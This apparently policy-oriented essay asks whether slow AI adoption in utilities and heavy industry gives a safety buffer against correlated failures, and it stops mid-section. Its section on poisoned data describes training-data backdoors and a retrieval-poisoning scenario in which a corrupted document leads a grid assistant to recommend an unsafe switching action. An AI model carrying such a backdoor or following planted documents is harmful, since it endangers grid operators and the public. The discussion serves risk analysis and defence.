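# Should slow AI adoption in utilities and heavy industry be encouraged as a safety buffer?

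## What would it mean to use slow adoption as a safety buffer?

Electricity, gas and water companies and heavy manufacturers, such as steelmakers and chemical producers, depend on computers to run physical equipment. They have a reputation for being slow to add artificial intelligence (AI) to that equipment. Some people think this slowness is useful because, if a popular AI product turned out to be faulty or an attacker subverted it, plants that had never installed it would keep working. On this view, governments might do well to leave the slowness alone or even encourage it. Others see it as a weakness, because attackers have no reason to delay their own use of AI.

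The term "safety buffer" covers two different benefits. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a plant works and where it might use AI.

### Inside a control loop

In a power station's boiler, water in a steel drum turns to steam, which drives a turbine. The water level in the drum has to stay within a band, because the boiler tubes overheat if it is too low and water can carry over into the turbine if it is too high. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates valves, pumps, breakers and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the level the engineers want, called the set point, and sends a correction to the valve that feeds water into the drum. If the level is low, the valve opens a little, the level rises, and the sensor sends a new reading. The cycle then repeats, with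 no person taking part in it. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the cycle time of such loops as anything from milliseconds to minutes.

The operator supervises the loop from a screen that displays levels, pressures and alarms, and can change the set point or take over the valve. On a large site, a supervisory computer may also send set points to many PLCs at once. Engineers call the whole arrangement that runs a process an industrial control system (ICS). Operational technology (OT) is a broader term for all the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, including a building's heating and door locks, as distinct from office IT.

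A plant may also have a safety system, which is equipment separate from the control loop that shuts the process down when it leaves safe limits, whatever the main controls are doing. In the boiler, it would cut off the fuel once the water fell below a fixed level. The safety system is valuable because it is independent of the main controls. The NRC's *Item C-13*, an old entry in the US nuclear regulator's list of safety concerns, includes the case where control and safety systems share the same sensors, since one bad sensor could then give both a false reading. Designers used to keep safety systems physically apart from everything else, but according to NIST some newer products let them communicate with the main controls. Not every plant has a full safety system. They are typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear stations, while a small water works may rely mostly on alarms and an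 alert operator. The last resort is manual operation, running the equipment by hand without the digital control system.

### How a plant differs from an office

Office computers last three to five years, while operational technology (OT) lasts 10 to 15 by NIST's estimate, and sometimes longer. An office worker can restart a laptop at lunchtime to install an update, but the owner of a boiler controller must plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant have to test the update before the outage. Often only one vendor can service the system, and a plant that installs someone else's software without that vendor's approval may lose its support. Office IT puts protecting data first, whereas a plant puts human safety first and the process second, because a wrong command can burst a pipe or injure someone.

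Plants change slowly for reasons unrelated to AI. As a result, some of their equipment runs operating systems that vendors no longer patch, and NIST judges such equipment to be at greater risk of attack.

Old controllers can do little to defend themselves, so plants rely heavily on segmentation, which means dividing networks so that someone who enters one part cannot easily reach another. A common scheme, the Purdue model, ranks everything from sensors and valves at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Firewalls let each level communicate only with its neighbours, so a computer in the accounts department should have no direct route to a PLC. Some plants also install one-way gateways, whose hardware can pass data out of the plant but physically cannot send anything back.

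### Four depths of AI

The boiler loop already runs itself, but it contains no AI. Engineers wrote its rules. The US nuclear regulator draws the line clearly in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027: automation acts on rules that someone set in advance, while in an autonomous system training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. (Control engineers call any loop that corrects itself from its own measurements "closed". "Closed-loop AI" has a narrower meaning, given below.)

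A plant can integrate AI at four depths. The examples in the table are adapted from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies.

| Depth | Example | What a wrong output does |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | A language model helps staff to schedule work orders and write reports. | It spoils a document or a plan, which staff may or may not notice. |
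| Monitoring | A model learns a generator's normal readings and flags early signs of a fault. | It misses a fault or raises a false alarm. |
| Advisory AI: the AI recommends an action, and a person takes or refuses it | A model suggests a new set point to the operator. | It does harm if the operator accepts it. |
| Closed-loop AI: the AI changes the settings of equipment without a person approving each change | A model inside a controller balances load between machines. | The equipment moves. |

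The depth of adoption depends on what the AI can do, which its place on the network doesn't reliably show. CISA notes that some modern programmable logic controllers run small pre-trained models. One model may only monitor the process, classifying readings to spot anomalies, while another in the same kind of controller may help control it by keeping it in a safe state. A rule against "AI in controllers" would cover both the monitoring and the control.

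The difference between advisory and closed-loop AI is also smaller than it looks, because an operator who accepts every suggestion is no longer checking the AI, even if the procedure manual requires it. For the most autonomous systems, the NRC distinguishes machine decisions that a person supervises from those that no one does, and it expects that systems with less human oversight may need closer scrutiny. The value of supervision depends partly on speed, because a person can supervise a model that adjusts a set point once an hour but will mostly see what a millisecond loop has done only afterward.

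### Failing together

When a single plant fails, the grid or regional water network usually has some spare capacity to absorb the loss. The buffer is meant to guard against correlated failure, in which several sites fail together more often than they would by chance.

Shared software can make simultaneous failures much more likely. If two plants each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious control failure in any year, and the causes are unrelated, both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If instead a tenth of each plant's failures come from software they share, and that software always fails at both plants at once, the shared fault alone stops both about once in a thousand years. The joint risk is then nearly eleven times what it was, although neither plant has become less reliable on its own. If a hundred plants used the same software, the shared fault would still stop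 them all about once in a thousand years, which unrelated failures would in practice never do. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to software in digital control systems.

A common-mode failure is a correlated failure caused by something the sites share, such as a model, supplier or update. Standards bodies call this a common cause failure and reserve "common mode" for cases where things fail in the same manner, but the difference hardly matters for policy, so one term can cover both. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, notes alongside its definition that common causes make redundancy less effective. For example, a backup controller offers little protection if it runs the same faulty model as the main one.

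A cascade, by contrast, is a failure that spreads because one system depends on another that has failed. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, describe an electricity substation that supplies a water utility's pumping stations; if the substation goes down, the pumps may stop even though nothing is wrong with them. (Grid engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the uncontrolled loss of one part of a power network after another.) Cascades seem to be common but seldom spread far. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) cites statistics built from media reports in which systems four or five steps down a chain of dependence rarely suffered. Press accounts probably miss faint effects at that distance, so the finding deserves some caution.

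Common-mode failures and cascades can combine. A shared fault might stop thirty substations in the same hour, and each outage could then start its own cascade.

### A firebreak or a delay

Slow adoption could act as a firebreak, because a shared fault cannot reach sites that do not use the faulty component. Shorthill and colleagues say a common cause failure in software needs both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which carries the cause to several components. A firebreak removes the coupling but leaves the fault in place. If 40 out of 100 plants have never installed a certain model, a flaw in that model can directly stop at most 60.

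How much protection this gives depends on which forty plants they are, since forty small works may account for a very small share of national supply. The protection also covers only direct effects. A water works with no AI still loses its pumps if the faulty model shuts down the substation that feeds it. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against faults unrelated to AI, and all forty plants may use the same ageing PLC.

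A safety buffer does not strictly require slow adoption. If half the plants bought one AI product and half bought another, a flaw in one would not affect the plants using the other, provided the two products did not share an underlying model or supplier. Network segmentation is no substitute, because it hinders an intruder moving between networks, while a bad update can reach each plant separately through its normal update channel.

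Slow adoption could also give plants time to learn before committing. Plants that wait can see which products fail, and how, before they sign a contract for equipment they may have to keep for 10 to 15 years. But this requires other plants to adopt first and share what they learn. If they don't share it, a plant that waits five years benefits only from whatever improvements vendors made in the meantime. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure that cybersecurity had well-established channels for sharing information and AI had no equivalent.

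Slow adoption can provide either benefit without the other. If every plant waited five years while researchers and a few pilot sites tested a model thoroughly, and all of them then installed it in the same month, the delay would have allowed time for testing but left no firebreak. If a third of plants refused AI for good and took no interest in how the others fared, they would form a durable firebreak, but nobody would learn anything from it. Anyone who argues for slow adoption as a firebreak therefore has to specify which plants should stay without a given product and for how long, while anyone who argues for it as a delay has to specify what the waiting plants will find out.

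### Slowness by accident and slowness by policy

Most slow adoption is unplanned. It happens because outages are hard to schedule, vendors are cautious and money is short. Participants in the CSET workshop thought that differences in resources between infrastructure providers had a major effect on their prospects of adopting AI. If so, the plants without AI are often the poorer ones, and no planner would choose plants as a safety buffer for that reason. Unplanned slowness can also end without anyone deciding to end it. CISA observes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, so a plant might acquire it with its next routine replacement, along with every other customer of the same vendor.

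A government can deliberately slow adoption by requiring approval for some uses, advising against others, or declining to subsidise early adoption. The December 2025 guidance takes the second approach when it urges limits on AI control without a person in the loop. Unlike accidental slowness, a policy can target one depth of adoption and leave the rest alone. It should be credited only with the delay it adds. If plants would have waited ten years anyway, a rule requiring them to wait ten years adds paperwork but no delay.

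### The opposing worry

Critics of waiting fear a defensive asymmetry, in which attackers use a capability that defenders do not. An attacker with AI may find weaknesses and write malicious code faster than a plant's staff can respond, and a plant that has deferred AI must defend itself with older tools. These critics argue that deferring AI to prevent one kind of disaster makes another more likely.

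Evidence could help decide between these positions. The firebreak argument gains support if a fault in a shared product stops many plants while similar plants without the product keep running. The case for delay is stronger if late adopters avoid the mistakes early adopters made, and weaker if they repeat them. The critics' case is stronger if, among plants of similar age and staffing, intruders get into those without AI monitoring more often or go unnoticed there for longer. Both sides could be right about different depths of adoption, since the critics mostly want AI for monitoring and the other side mostly worries about AI that takes actions.

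Plants that are slow to adopt AI may well also be slow to patch software and replace old controllers, which leaves them open to attack whether or not AI is involved. A break-in at such a plant is therefore weak evidence about AI unless investigators can show that an ordinary patch or a better firewall would not have stopped it.

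## Are utilities and heavy industry in fact slow to adopt AI?

By the broadest measure, the share of companies using at least one AI technology, European utilities are ahead of companies overall. In 2025, the share was 34% among electricity and utility companies in the EU and 20% among all companies, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which draws on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. It was more than 60% among information and communication companies, and mostly below 12% in construction, transport and hospitality.

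Utilities' lead in AI use is recent. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) reports that 9% of utilities used AI in 2021, when the average was 8%. Their use nearly quadrupled in four years, while the average rose by a factor of two and a half. Company size may explain some of the gap, because utilities are probably larger than the typical firm and large companies are more likely to use AI (28% did in 2021, compared with 6% of small ones).

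There is no equally clear figure for American utilities. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), based on a fortnightly survey, gives a national rate of 19.8% in early May 2026 and separate rates for information, finance and retail, but not for utilities. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, summarise the same survey and name manufacturing among the sectors that lag, but they don't single out utilities either. The national rate has continued to rise since May, reaching 25.0% in the fortnight ending 1 November, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the official results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

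### Four answers for manufacturing

Adoption in heavy industry is harder to measure because these surveys group steelworks with bakeries and furniture makers under manufacturing. Even for manufacturing as a whole, estimates of AI adoption range from about 5% to about 23%.

Two of them come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note on what happened when the Census Bureau changed its question. The rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, implying a rise from just under 5% to just over 12%. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier, mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. The European figure is second-hand, from Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026).

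| Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| US manufacturers, 2025, old question | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | about 5% |
| US manufacturers, late 2025, new question | AI in any business function, past two weeks | about 12% |
| EU manufacturers with ten or more staff, probably 2025 | Any AI technology | 17.3% |
| US manufacturing plants, 2021 | Any AI at the plant | 22.8% |

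The 2024 date that Inzonex gives for the European manufacturing figure looks wrong. Its rates for construction, transport and hospitality in the same year (10.8%, 11.2% and 12.0%) closely fit what data.europa.eu reports for 2025. If the manufacturing figure is also from 2025, manufacturers were a little below that year's EU average of 20%, rather than above the 2024 average of 13.5%.

### Why the numbers disagree

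Wording matters a great deal. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", as Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, sets out. A factory that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could properly answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Nationally the rate went from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, by the reckoning of Goldschlag, who writes for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. (A second rewording, in October 2026, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. It hardly moved the rate.)

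Of the five big industries that Allen compared, manufacturing had the largest proportional jump, at 159%, and professional services the smallest, at 47%. If about 5% of manufacturers used AI in production and about 12% used it anywhere, roughly three in five of those with AI used it only outside production. This estimate is rough because the survey asked the two questions at different times and its sector figures have standard errors of one to three points.

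The plant survey is an outlier, since it found higher AI adoption in 2021 than the Census Bureau's regular survey found in 2025. It counted plants, so a company with twenty factories could appear twenty times. Plants also had to answer it, whereas only about a tenth of businesses respond to the regular survey. Its 22.8% figure is the share of plants with any AI at all, and when McElheran and colleagues weighted plants by how intensively they used AI, adoption was "far lower".

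Large firms are more likely to report using AI. Willison calculates from the official data that 40.7% of US firms with 250 or more employees were using AI in the autumn of 2026, compared with 21% to 23% of firms with fewer than 20. Most US firms are tiny, so a simple count mostly reflects them. Weighting by employment raises the national rate at the turn of 2026 from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Some weighting of this kind is also better than a count of firms for judging whether slow adoption provides a safety buffer.

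Finally, "any AI" is a very low bar. In 2021, Eurostat counted a firm as using AI if it used at least one technology from a list that ranged from speech recognition to machines that move autonomously. A utility that uses AI to transcribe customers' phone calls counts as much toward a figure like the 34% as one that uses it to operate valves.

### How deep the AI goes

How companies use AI is a better guide to the depth of adoption than whether they use it. In 2021, the most common purpose among utilities with AI was IT security, at 31%. Among manufacturers with AI, 40% used it in production processes, a deeper use than IT security. Inzonex's more recent figures show marketing and sales (30.4%) and administration (27.1%) as manufacturers' leading uses. If those figures are right, they suggest that much of the recent growth was in office uses. Among American businesses across all sectors, Bonney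 and colleagues similarly found that AI users most often applied it to sales and marketing (52%) and least often to production, distribution and sourcing.

Official statistics barely cover AI that controls equipment. The closest category in Eurostat's 2021 survey, used by 1% of companies, was technology that lets machines move autonomously based on observations of their surroundings. That includes drones and self-driving vehicles but would probably exclude a model that adjusts the temperature of a furnace. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that the share of AI-using businesses with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% to 13.7% in a year. As a share of all businesses, that is a rise from about 0.7% to 2.6%. However, this category also covers systems that don't control equipment, such as one that approves refunds.

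In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a CSET workshop report, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed US government reports and research literature on finance, energy and water. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology, and only limited use of older kinds of machine learning. For water utilities, they found no current or near-term uses of AI in operational technology. But their sources on water were dated, and the Energy Department's summary was often unclear about what kind of AI it was describing. The review is also two years old, which is a long time in this field.

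The main recent source on AI inside industrial networks is a Takepoint Research survey sponsored by the publication Industrial Cyber and two companies that sell protection for those networks, Nozomi Networks and BlastWave. Nozomi's *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), which announced the results in July, reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function.

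Neither number is a good measure of adoption. The 87.7% includes any company that tentatively plans to start using AI next year, and the 7.9% excludes companies that rely on AI every day for a single security task. The sponsors benefit if readers conclude that every company is adopting AI and most are behind. The breakdown by task is more useful. In it, 33.8% reported using AI to detect threats and 31.5% to monitor networks, though these shares probably include pilots. Only 5.0% were using AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, in live OT security, and another 16.2% were trying them out.

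Nearly all of this is monitoring the network for intruders, which has no bearing on whether AI runs the boiler. A security tool can affect the equipment if it has permission to act, for instance by disconnecting a controller it flags as suspicious. Many companies don't seem to know whether their AI can do this. Nozomi Networks reported that only 11.9% of Takepoint's respondents had formally reviewed where a decision by AI could affect the equipment, disable a safety system or halt the plant.

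Some plants appear to have connected AI to their controls. SANS, a security training company, surveyed industrial organisations and scheduled a presentation of the results for 6 October 2026. Its announcement of the session, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists among the topics the risk from cloud-connected AI with "write-back access" to control systems, meaning AI that can send changes to the equipment as well as read from it. The announcement gives no count of such systems. Write-back access would not by itself show whether these industries are slow to adopt AI, because a person might still approve each change before it goes through.

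### Why operators hold back

Crichton and colleagues attribute the limited use of AI in operational technology partly to concern about causing errors in critical equipment. Certification makes addressing that concern expensive, because a plant that alters certified equipment will often have to show again that the equipment is safe. Safety is harder to show for a trained model than for rules an engineer wrote, especially if the vendor keeps retraining the model.

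Liability is also unsettled. If an operator follows a model's bad advice and wrecks a turbine, the operator, the plant's owner and the vendor could each plausibly blame another. In Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), uncertainty about legal consequences ranks second among the barriers reported by companies across all sectors. Responsibility can be just as unclear inside a company. One participant in the CSET workshop described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to one another.

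A lack of skills was the most common barrier in Eurostat's list, at 70.3%. Statistics Canada singled out manufacturing as one of two industries with a shortage of skilled workers. A plant needs people who understand both the industrial process and the AI model, and there are few of them.

Old equipment also hinders adoption. McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was associated with newer digital infrastructure, such as cloud computing, but not with older on-site systems. Many plants have these older systems, and some deliberately isolate their controllers from outside networks, which makes a cloud-based model awkward to connect.

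Money is another reason for slow adoption. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a working paper with US data from 2017 and 2021, found that industrial AI reduced factories' productivity and profits at first, with gains only later. A manager who expects to lose money for a few years has a good reason to wait, unrelated to safety. Manufacturing plants in the McElheran survey most often cited cost and the lack of an applicable use as barriers. This kind of delay could end as soon as prices fall or plants find a use for AI.

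### Large and small operators

The reasons for limited AI use seem to vary with business size. In Canada, 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees said that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI, compared with 11.6% of those with one to four employees. The smallest businesses were more likely to consider AI irrelevant to them (41.4%, compared with 21.3% of the largest). These figures cover every industry, and small water utilities differ from small shops, but they fit the CSET workshop's view that there is a divide between infrastructure operators with more resources and those with fewer.

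In *AI Guardrails #2*, Bochman, of the engineering consultancy West Yost, expects small water utilities to adopt AI faster than large ones. He notes that many of these organisations will see 30% to 40% of their staff retire within a few years. A utility that loses the only technician who understands a pump station's faults may welcome a model that appears to explain them. Small utilities feel this pressure most and often can't afford formal security oversight. This is a forecast, and the figures by firm size so far suggest the opposite. Still, it's a reason to doubt that small operators will stay slow, because the staff shortages that make AI harder to install also increase the need for it.

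### Adoption that official figures miss

Shadow AI is AI that staff use at work without approval or record. The Census Bureau's results show some sign of it. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that 17.9% of businesses nationally said they used AI, but 22.6% said their employees used it for work tasks.

The gap of nearly five points does not measure shadow AI, however, because the question about businesses covered the past two weeks and the question about employees covered the past six months. Occasional use would produce a gap even if management had approved all of it. The gap could also understate shadow AI, because respondents could report only the use they knew about, and about one in ten did not know whether the business used AI. Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys, since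 executives now report high rates of use themselves, but thinks it may still be a substantive problem for organisations.

Shadow AI can affect a plant's operations as well as its office work, without anyone installing anything. An operator who types a list of alarms into a chatbot on a phone and does what it suggests is using advisory AI, although the plant's records would show none. An engineer might also ask a chatbot to write part of a controller's program. The controller would contain no AI, but a mistake in the chatbot's code could still move a valve. No one knows how often either happens.

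Adoption figures can also leave out AI built into suppliers' products. According to Bochman, some water utilities have tried to ban generative AI, but the bans may fail once it arrives in new versions of the control and maintenance software they already use. A manager at such a utility could then answer a survey in good faith by saying that it had no AI.

### The depths at which the sector is slow

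European utilities are not slow to adopt AI for office work, and manufacturers are only somewhat behind the average. AI monitoring is further along than these industries' reputation suggests, at least for network security, where many operators have started adopting it but few have finished. There is hardly any evidence on advisory AI, and even an operator's own records are unreliable because of shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval.

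Adoption is most likely to be slow in closed-loop control. American manufacturers mostly kept AI out of production altogether, and the 2024 search of government reports found very little AI in operational technology. This fits a wider thesis that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. But it may not be slow by the standards of industrial machinery. The first industrial robot entered service in 1961, and Goldschlag points out that sixty years later only 12% of US manufacturing establishments had robots.

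The case that plants have been slow to adopt closed-loop AI, which controls equipment itself, rests largely on how rarely anyone reports such systems. Official surveys do not measure their use directly. If plants began handing control to AI in large numbers, the national statistics would barely change, because most of those plants would already have been counted as AI users for having a chatbot in the office.

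## How could shared AI make many plants fail at once?

A flaw can stop many plants at once only if they share it and something triggers it in all of them at about the same time. A flaw that appears only when a boiler reaches an unusual pressure would stop different plants in different months, and the grid could absorb those failures one by one. Flaws with a common trigger, such as a software update, a heatwave, an attacker's command or a sudden change in electricity prices, are more worrying. AI could bring both the flaw and the trigger to many plants in several ways.

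### One model behind many plants

The simplest way is through a faulty update. Suppose a vendor sells a model that controls the fuel supply in gas-fired power stations. The vendor retrains it on data that include few very cold nights, tests it on similar data and sends it to every customer in the same week. The model works well until the first hard frost, when it sets the fuel supply incorrectly at every station. The safety systems shut the stations down, as intended, and the region loses all of them within an hour.

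An attacker who broke into the vendor could use the same update channel, and would need one break-in instead of dozens. *SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, notes that one upstream compromise can reach every operator that relies on the same model or supplier.

Plants that buy from different vendors may still share a model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains a general-purpose model, other companies adapt it for particular uses, and a customer buys the result. Companies in the chain often withhold what they know about a model's flaws for commercial reasons. Some flaws also come from how the parts interact, and nobody sees them until a customer uses the product. Three utilities could therefore buy an alarm-sorting tool, a maintenance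 assistant and a code generator from three companies, and learn only during an outage that all three products depended on one developer's model. A list of the components in each AI product would help buyers check, but Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for making such lists as immature.

### Poisoned data and documents

An attacker can also plant samples in a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the test data don't contain that condition. The attacker could make many plants fail at once by choosing a trigger that reaches all of them on the same day.

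Many AI assistants also look up documents each time they answer a question, so a false document can mislead them even if the model itself is sound. Thapa and colleagues describe how this might happen on an electricity grid. A transmission operator installs a vendor's assistant to help staff sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor advisories, and an attacker corrupts one of these sources. Later, when the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and a tired employee with little time accepts it. The action may change protection settings or the assumptions used to dispatch power stations, which puts more strain on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other tools reuse the same false information, and staff take longer to work out what has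 gone wrong.

The scenario involves one operator and advisory AI. Many operators could fail at once, in a common-mode failure, if the false document were in a source they all use, such as a vendor's advisory feed, and the same grid disturbance led them all to consult it. Buying a different model would then give little protection. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers voting on an action, with two votes needed to approve it. When all three read the same faulty evidence, they approved the unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Giving the reviewers different model labels lowered the figure only to 96.8%, while giving them separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The simulated reviewers were programmed to fail when their evidence was faulty, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how real models behave.

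### Agents that react alike

Many AI agents can also cause trouble together when none of them is faulty. Supply and demand on an electricity grid must match from second to second, and the grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Every device on the grid can read the same frequency, and every trading program can read the same price.

Suppose a million households have batteries that can each draw 5 kilowatts, and each household has an AI agent that buys electricity when it is cheap. If the price drops at midnight and every agent starts charging at once, demand jumps by 5 gigawatts (GW), the output of several large power stations. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner wanted and the agents came from twenty unrelated vendors, because they would all be responding to the same price. Many agents could also disconnect at once if they had learned to do so at the same grid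 frequency reading.

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, work through a similar case. They are researchers at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German institute, and they imagine a "smart grid" where AI agents trade electricity for households, for companies that pool household equipment, and for larger producers. Herd behaviour develops in four steps:

1. A minor piece of news, such as a forecast of renewable output, crosses a threshold that several trading agents use.
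2. Those agents buy, and the price rises slightly.
3. Other agents and human traders who follow price movements see the rise and buy too.
4. Trade publications report the rising price, which sets off more buying.

The price stops reflecting the cost of generating electricity, then collapses when a power station fails or traders take their profits. Darius and colleagues cite research that found such herding in energy markets during extreme swings in the oil price and past crises. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010. They conclude that making each agent's decisions safe does not ensure that the agents behave safely as a group.

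The herding scenario describes a price crash, not a blackout. To cause a blackout, the agents would have to control enough equipment for their shared reaction to overwhelm the grid's reserves, as the million batteries might. Variety among agents protects the market only in some cases. In the German scenario, agents that sell when prices rise and buy when they fall dampen the swings. But when some agents follow the herd, others oppose it and a few send misleading signals to exploit the rest, the market can become chaotic. If competing companies buy their bidding software from one supplier, their prices may also rise together without any agreement between them, though this would mostly cost customers money.

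### The beta factor

The beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, also gives a way to calculate how often two units will fail together. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces it to Fleming and describes it as still the default model of shared failures in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control equipment. Let q be the probability that one unit fails in a year, and b the beta factor. The shared cause then has probability bq. Each unit also has probability (1 − b)q of failing for its own reasons, so the probability that both happen to do so is that number squared. The probability that the two units fail together is therefore

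((1 − b)q)² + bq

The sum slightly overcounts, because both things could happen in the same year, but the error is tiny when q is small.

In the earlier example of two plants, q = 0.01 and b = 0.1. The probability that both fail is about 0.0011, of which the shared cause contributes 0.001 and coincidence contributes 0.009², or 0.000081. If the failures were independent, the probability would be 0.0001. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the joint failures.

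Under this formula, better equipment is also only a partial remedy. If engineers halve q to 0.005, independent units fail together a quarter as often, but with b still at 0.1, the probability of a joint failure falls only by about half, to 0.0005.

A change that makes every plant more reliable can still make joint failure more likely. Suppose two plants use unrelated control systems that each fail with probability 0.02 a year. Both then switch to the same AI, which lowers that probability to 0.01 but has a beta factor of 0.1. Each plant now fails half as often, but the probability that both fail in the same year rises from 0.0004 to 0.0011.

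The beta factor is much less informative about large groups than about pairs. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several mathematical models of shared failure in systems of 30 components, with the beta factor between any two components set to the same value. In the most stressed case, the average number of components lost in the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15, depending on the model. A grid that could routinely handle the loss of 2 stations might black out if it lost 15.

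### One model's share of the grid

The largest loss a shared AI model can cause depends on how much output it controls. Suppose power stations with a combined output of 60 GW are running, and the grid operator holds reserves that can replace a sudden loss of 3 GW, or 5% of that output. If a faulty model trips (automatically shuts down) every station that uses it, the reserves can cover the loss only if those stations supply no more than 5% of the output. At exactly 5%, the loss would use all the reserves.

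| Output under AI control | How the market divides | Loss if one model fails | Reserves hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | One model | 3.6 GW | No |
| 40% | One model | 24 GW | No |
| 40% | Ten models with 4% each | 2.4 GW | Yes |
| 80% | Twenty models with 4% each | 2.4 GW | Yes |

The danger depends on how much output a single model controls, not on the rate of adoption alone. This is why the grid with 80% of its output under AI control survives the fault, while the grid with only 6% fails because one model controls more than the 5% limit. Slow adoption guarantees protection only while all AI together controls less than 5% of output, since no single model can then exceed the limit. Above that level, a market that adopts AI slowly but relies mainly on one model is more exposed than one that adopts it quickly but uses many models.

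The relevant figure is a product's share of the output running when it fails. A model used only in gas-fired stations might control 4% of a country's electricity over a year but 12% on a windless winter evening. Products built on the same underlying model also count as one for any flaw in that model, so two of the 4% products in the table could together cause a loss of 4.8 GW. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which deals with groups of AI agents that vote on decisions, similarly recommends measuring how much voting weight could go to the same wrong answer, because a count of different providers can overstate their independence.

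The calculation applies to closed-loop AI, which can trip a station by itself. With advisory AI, some operators would reject a bad recommendation and others would act on it later, so the loss would probably be smaller and more gradual. A shared flaw in monitoring AI could make many plants miss the same intruder or the same early sign of damage without tripping the plants itself. Any harm would come from the intrusion or damage that went undetected. A fault in office AI would delay paperwork.

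### Why plants might choose the same model anyway

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if every field contains the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

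In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms then hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. It would often do better using its own evaluator, which might not repeat the algorithm's mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if they both used their own evaluators.

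The proof does not apply directly to power stations, because they don't compete for a pool of candidates. But they do have the same incentive problem, as the case of the two plants that halved their own failure rates showed. A plant manager who picks the most reliable model on the market gets the whole benefit of that choice, while the added risk of a joint failure falls mostly on other grid users.

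Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes, mainly with hiring in mind, that monoculture is less of a problem than critics have supposed. The number of jobs is the same however firms choose, so a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds a limit on the harm in a hiring market. This reassurance doesn't carry over to a grid, which has only its reserves to draw on when forty stations trip.

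Another of Hedden and Raghavan's points does apply to plants. Harmful outcomes may be easier to trace and correct with a single algorithm, whereas a regulator with twenty models to examine might examine each one badly. Hedden and Raghavan also show that combining several algorithms in one package can match the performance of a varied market, although they are unsure this is practical. For plants, such a package would still have one vendor and one update channel.

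### Do different models make different mistakes?

The table of market shares is based on the assumption that a flaw in one model does not affect the others. There is now considerable evidence that this assumption is too optimistic for language models.

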